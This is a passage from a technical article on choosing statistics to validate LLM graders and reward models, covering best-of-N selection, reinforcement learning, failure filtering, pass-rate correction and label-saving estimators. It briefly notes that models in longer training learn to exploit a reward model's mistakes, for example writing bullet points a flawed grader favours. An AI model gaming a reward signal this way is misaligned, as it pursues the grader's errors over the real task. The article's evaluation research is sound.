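Comparing many graders requires a stricter significance threshold. Twenty-one graders form 210 pairs, and even if all the graders were equally good, about ten pairs on average would differ at the 5 percent level by chance.

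## Choosing a statistic for the grader's use

The table shows the results for the three-grader example. For MAE and RMSE, lower is better. The last six rows use the cut-off of 4.

| Statistic | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, pooled | 1.00 | 0.856 | 0.861 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.861 |
| Kendall's $\tau_b$ | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.775 |
| Somers' D | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
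| Pairwise Difference Pearson | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Pearson, whole systems | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAE | 1.20 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| RMSE | 1.50 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Concordance coefficient (quadratic weighted kappa) | 0.444 | 0.848 | 0.80 |
| AUC for pass or fail | 1.00 | 0.867 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 for "pass" | 0.75 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.733 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.733 | 1.00 |
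| Cohen's kappa | 0.529 | 0.467 | 1.00 |
| Phi | 0.60 | 0.467 | 1.00 |

Of the graders in the first section, Grader A is suited to ranking answers, Grader B to publishing scores without adjustment, and Grader C to filtering out failures.

This advice changes if a little labelled data is available, because A's only fault is its scale. After a straight-line correction and a higher cut-off, A is the best grader for all three users. In practice the correction takes more labels than in this example, because real scores scatter around the line. Rescaling cannot fix B's reversed pairs or C's ties, which need a different grader or a different grading method, such as averaging several runs or comparing two answers side by side.

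The evaluator should look mainly at order and correlation if someone will correct the scores before using them, but give more weight to errors in the scores and verdicts if they will be used uncorrected.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write several answers to a prompt and keep the one the grader scores highest, a method called best-of-N. The grader only has to rank answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter how lenient it is or how well its scores reflect prompt difficulty. Statistics that compare answers to the same prompt, such as pairwise accuracy and Pairwise Difference Pearson, measure this ability, but a pooled correlation, which combines answers to different prompts, may not.

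*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows how much pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which amounts to computing Pairwise Difference Pearson, lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores, so only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47 comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

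The study also measured the benefit of using the grader directly, with a statistic called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the grader's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

If random picks have an average quality of 0.60, the best answers 0.80 and the grader's picks 0.64, the grader gains 0.04 out of a possible 0.20, so recovery is 20 percent. GPT-5's recovery was 21 percent. It picked the best answer for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent for random choice.

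Ties caused much of the loss, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. On the 7,000 pairs described in the section on ties, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers side by side raised recovery from 21 to 61 percent. That set included 500 easy pairs, which inflate the result, and side-by-side comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four answers.

A benchmark that tests this kind of choice can predict best-of-N results well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models, which are graders trained on preference data to score answers. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must find the one correct answer among four. When 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests, the quality of their choices had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The reward models varied widely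 in quality, which tends to raise the correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two good ones.

### Training on a grader's scores

Reinforcement learning also depends on how a grader orders answers to the same prompt, but a correct order is not enough. In the usual methods, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the push on answer $y$ is

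$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes the answer, $r(y)$ is the grader's score and $\bar r$ is the average score of the model's answers.

Suppose the model writes two answers with equal probability. If the grader scores them 1 and 0, the push on the better answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the push is only 0.005, so training is much slower even though the grader still ranks the answers correctly. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but it would not help with a grader that spreads its scores widely only for answers the model rarely writes.

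Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow whenever the grader gives similar scores to the model's likely answers, however accurate the grader is. They also trained a language model with six reward models, using another reward model in place of human judgment. One of the six ranked answers perfectly but gave them similar scores, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. The table shows how three properties of the reward models correlated with the true improvement after one pass through the data.

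| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard data set | −0.51 |

These correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The artificial reward model lowers both accuracy correlations because it has perfect accuracy but leads to slow training. Variance and accuracy on the model's own answers rank the other five reward models in the same order, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the model eventually learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

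*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some wrong rankings are harmless or even useful. Suppose a model writes an excellent answer with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.30 and bad ones otherwise, and their true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44. If training pushes the model toward each answer by its probability times its score's distance above the average, the push is 0.37 for the mediocre answer and only 0.014 for the excellent one. Training then concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stall there for a long time. A grader that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1 prevents this and raises the push toward the excellent answer to 0.020.

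Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted ranking accuracy so that a wrong ranking doesn't count against the grader if the worse answers all score below the model's average, because training would not reinforce those answers. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the language models' improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

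Malik and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained one language model with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy can therefore rule out bad reward models, but it is a poor way to choose among decent ones.

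Two graders with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects on a model trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with each of two graders whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The model kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the grader, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. The team had Gemini 3 Pro compare the graders' explanations of their verdicts with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. For example, a grader might correctly prefer the more sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points, and the model would then learn to write bullet points.

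Across the graders tested, plain accuracy had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's performance, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned. Without one outlier, RRM-32B, the published results for the other six graders give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasoning still helps, and it gave warning of the one collapse, but plain accuracy is more informative than the original figures suggest.

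The form of the verdict also matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 when graders judged answers against a list of criteria. The ratings produced fewer ties between answers in all eight settings, and training with them produced a better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two graders, they led to a better model in seven of eight comparisons, although that grader's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Several of the gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so this is only moderate evidence for finer scales.

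A grader's accuracy can also change during training, because the model's answers change. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports a grader that predicts the results of real runs. When the researchers left it unchanged, its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.37, worse than chance. A version they repeatedly recalibrated on real results stayed at 0.61. Graders don't always decline this way. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout 100 training steps.

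A developer who plans to train on a grader's scores should therefore measure its pairwise accuracy within each input, using answers from the model to be trained. The developer should also measure how often scores tie and how widely they spread, and repeat all these checks during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) also recommends checking the calibration of the scores, which current reward-model benchmarks can overlook. A short trial run is still worth doing, since none of these statistics reliably predicts the result of training.

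### Filtering out failures

A filter acts on each output separately, so the evaluator needs to know how many failures it misses and how many good outputs it stops at the cut-off in use. Precision and recall separate these two errors, while accuracy, F1, kappa and phi each combine them into one number. With the errors separated, the evaluator can weight each by the harm it does.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are failures, and the developer is choosing between two cut-offs for the same grader. The last two rows show the weighted total of the errors, with each false alarm counted as 1.

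| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 980 | 196 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Cost if a miss costs 20 | 1,180 | 996 |
| Cost if a miss costs 50 | 1,480 | 2,196 |

F1 is much higher at the high cut-off. But the low cut-off produces 30 fewer misses and 784 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever one miss is worse than about 26 false alarms. That may well be true for dangerous medical advice but is unlikely for spelling mistakes.

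If the grader outputs a reliable probability of failure, the cut-off follows directly from the costs. Stopping an output is worthwhile when its probability of failure exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the grader should flag any output whose probability of being a failure is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. A language model's stated confidence is often not a reliable probability, so the evaluator should first check that about 2 percent of the outputs to which the model assigns a 2 percent chance of failure are failures.

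Recall is hard to measure when failures are rare. At a 2 percent failure rate, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 20 failures. If the grader catches 18 of them, its recall in the sample is 0.90, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. Labelling more good outputs would narrow the interval for the false-alarm rate but not the one for recall.

### Estimating a pass rate

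Many benchmarks report only the share of outputs that the grader passes. This share can be wrong even if the grader is fairly accurate, because false passes and false fails rarely cancel. The equation in the section on yes-or-no verdicts links the observed pass rate to the true one.

Solving it for the true rate $\theta$, with $p$ for the observed rate and sensitivity as another name for recall, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model graders:

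$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a grader passes 60 percent of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true share of good outputs is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. With 50 good outputs out of 100, the grader would pass 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, which matches the 60 percent pass rate.

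Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true pass rate. This grader's errors cancel when the true rate is 75 percent. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones, so weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. If the grader has judged $n$ outputs, and people have labelled $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

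$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

Running the grader on more outputs reduces only the first term. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs, the estimate of 0.50 has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, even if the grader judges millions of outputs. The denominator makes the margin much wider for weak graders. Halving sensitivity + specificity − 1 would double it if nothing else changed.

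Lee and colleagues simulated this grader with 1,000 test outputs and 200 labels. The ordinary confidence interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while their corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time. On Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate similar models.

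With 200 human labels, one could also skip the grader and have people judge 200 random outputs. For a true pass rate of 0.50, the margin of error would be ±7 points, compared with the ±9 points given above for the corrected grader. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader is more precise than human judgment alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, and 0.85 is enough only when half the outputs pass. At 0.90, the corrected grader is more precise for true pass rates between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

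The Rogan–Gladen correction has one clear advantage over its rivals: the labelled outputs can have a different pass rate from the new ones. Another method uses labelled data to convert each of the grader's scores into an expected human score, then averages the results. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that this method needs fewer labels when the two pass rates match. When the labelled pass rate was 0.30 or 0.70 and differed from the new one, that method's estimate was off by 0.14. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.007.

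But the correction requires the grader to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the new outputs. Suppose the specificity of 0.7 was measured on outputs from several models, but the grader is more lenient towards one of them and its specificity there is only 0.5. If half of this model's outputs are good, the grader passes 70 percent, and the formula returns 0.67 instead of 0.50. Evaluators who compare models should therefore label some outputs from each model.

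### Saving human labels

A grader can also supplement human judgment instead of replacing it. The section on correlation described a way to estimate how much better one system is than another from a few human scores and many grader scores. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and its estimate is

$$\hat\delta = \lambda\,\bar g_U + (\bar h_L - \lambda\,\bar g_L)$$

Here $\bar h_L$ is the average difference between the two systems' human scores on the labelled inputs, $\bar g_L$ is the grader's average difference on the same inputs, and $\bar g_U$ is its average difference on the unlabelled ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the grader gets.

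For example, suppose people score the first system 0.30 points higher than the second on the labelled inputs. The grader scores it 0.50 points higher on those inputs but only 0.44 higher on the unlabelled ones, so the first system's lead seems to be slightly larger on the labelled inputs. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 0.44 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.24, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.27. If the labelled inputs are a random sample, any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate, because the grader's expected difference is the same in both groups and cancels out. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the grader's differences follow the human ones.

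In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao and colleagues turn this into a statistic for choosing a grader. For systems $i$ and $k$, let $r_{ik}$ be the Pearson correlation, across inputs, between the human and grader score differences. With $N$ systems, the prediction-powered saving ratio is the average squared correlation over all pairs:

$$\text{saving ratio} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k} r_{ik}^2$$

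When a grader's $r^2$ is 0.4, about 60 labelled inputs with the grader give the same precision as 100 without it, provided that unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones. With $L$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled inputs, the grader reduces the variance by a fraction $r^2 \times U/(L+U)$. If there are only four times as many unlabelled inputs as labelled ones, this grader reduces the variance by 32 percent.

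A grader with a negative correlation also saves labels, because the method gives it a negative $\lambda$. The three-grader example shows how the saving ratio differs from agreement. With the items divided between systems P and Q as before, the ratio is 1.00 for Grader A and 0.33 for both B and C. B and C would save the same number of labels, even though B ranks the two systems in the wrong order and C ranks them correctly. If there are no human labels for the new systems, the grader has to pick the better system unaided, so soft pairwise accuracy is the more relevant statistic.

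Gao and colleagues tested the method by drawing repeated samples from six WMT data sets. The 95 percent confidence intervals computed only from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model grader, were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Prediction-powered intervals with the same grader contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. With few labelled inputs, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, and a permutation test is safer. Having people score both systems on the same inputs also helps, because using different inputs for each system more than doubled the variance on all three data sets from 2022.

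The method fails if the labelled inputs are not representative, as Lee and colleagues show for pass rates. The earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, passes 60 percent of new outputs when half of them are good. If only a quarter of the labelled outputs are good, it passes 45 percent of those, which is 20 points too many. Subtracting 20 points from 60 percent gives an estimate of 40 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 50 percent.

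### One grader with several uses

One objection to choosing the statistic by use is that the same grader often has several uses. A developer may use it to pick answers, train the next model, block bad replies and report a pass rate. A grader chosen for one use may be poor at another, and readers of a published validation may have a use its authors never considered.

It is best to publish the data behind the statistic. For yes-or-no verdicts, the four counts of the confusion matrix are enough to calculate every statistic in the last six rows of the opening table. Readers can also use them to weight false positives and false negatives for their own purposes, or to estimate the grader's precision at a different failure rate. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend printing these counts next to any single figure, along with the judgment scale, the treatment of ties and abstentions, the share of items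 the grader judged and the method for combining results across criteria. Separate counts for each model and criterion are better still, because pooled counts can hide leniency towards one model.

For ratings and continuous scores, the equivalent is a file that lists the human score, grader's score, input and system for every output. Without the input and system columns, readers can't tell whether a grader finds the better of two answers to the same prompt or only recognizes easy prompts. The texts can stay private.

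Authors who publish every statistic still need to choose a main one, and they should choose it before they see the results. In the opening table, each of the three graders ranks first without a tie on at least three statistics, so anyone who chose afterwards could make a case for whichever grader they preferred.
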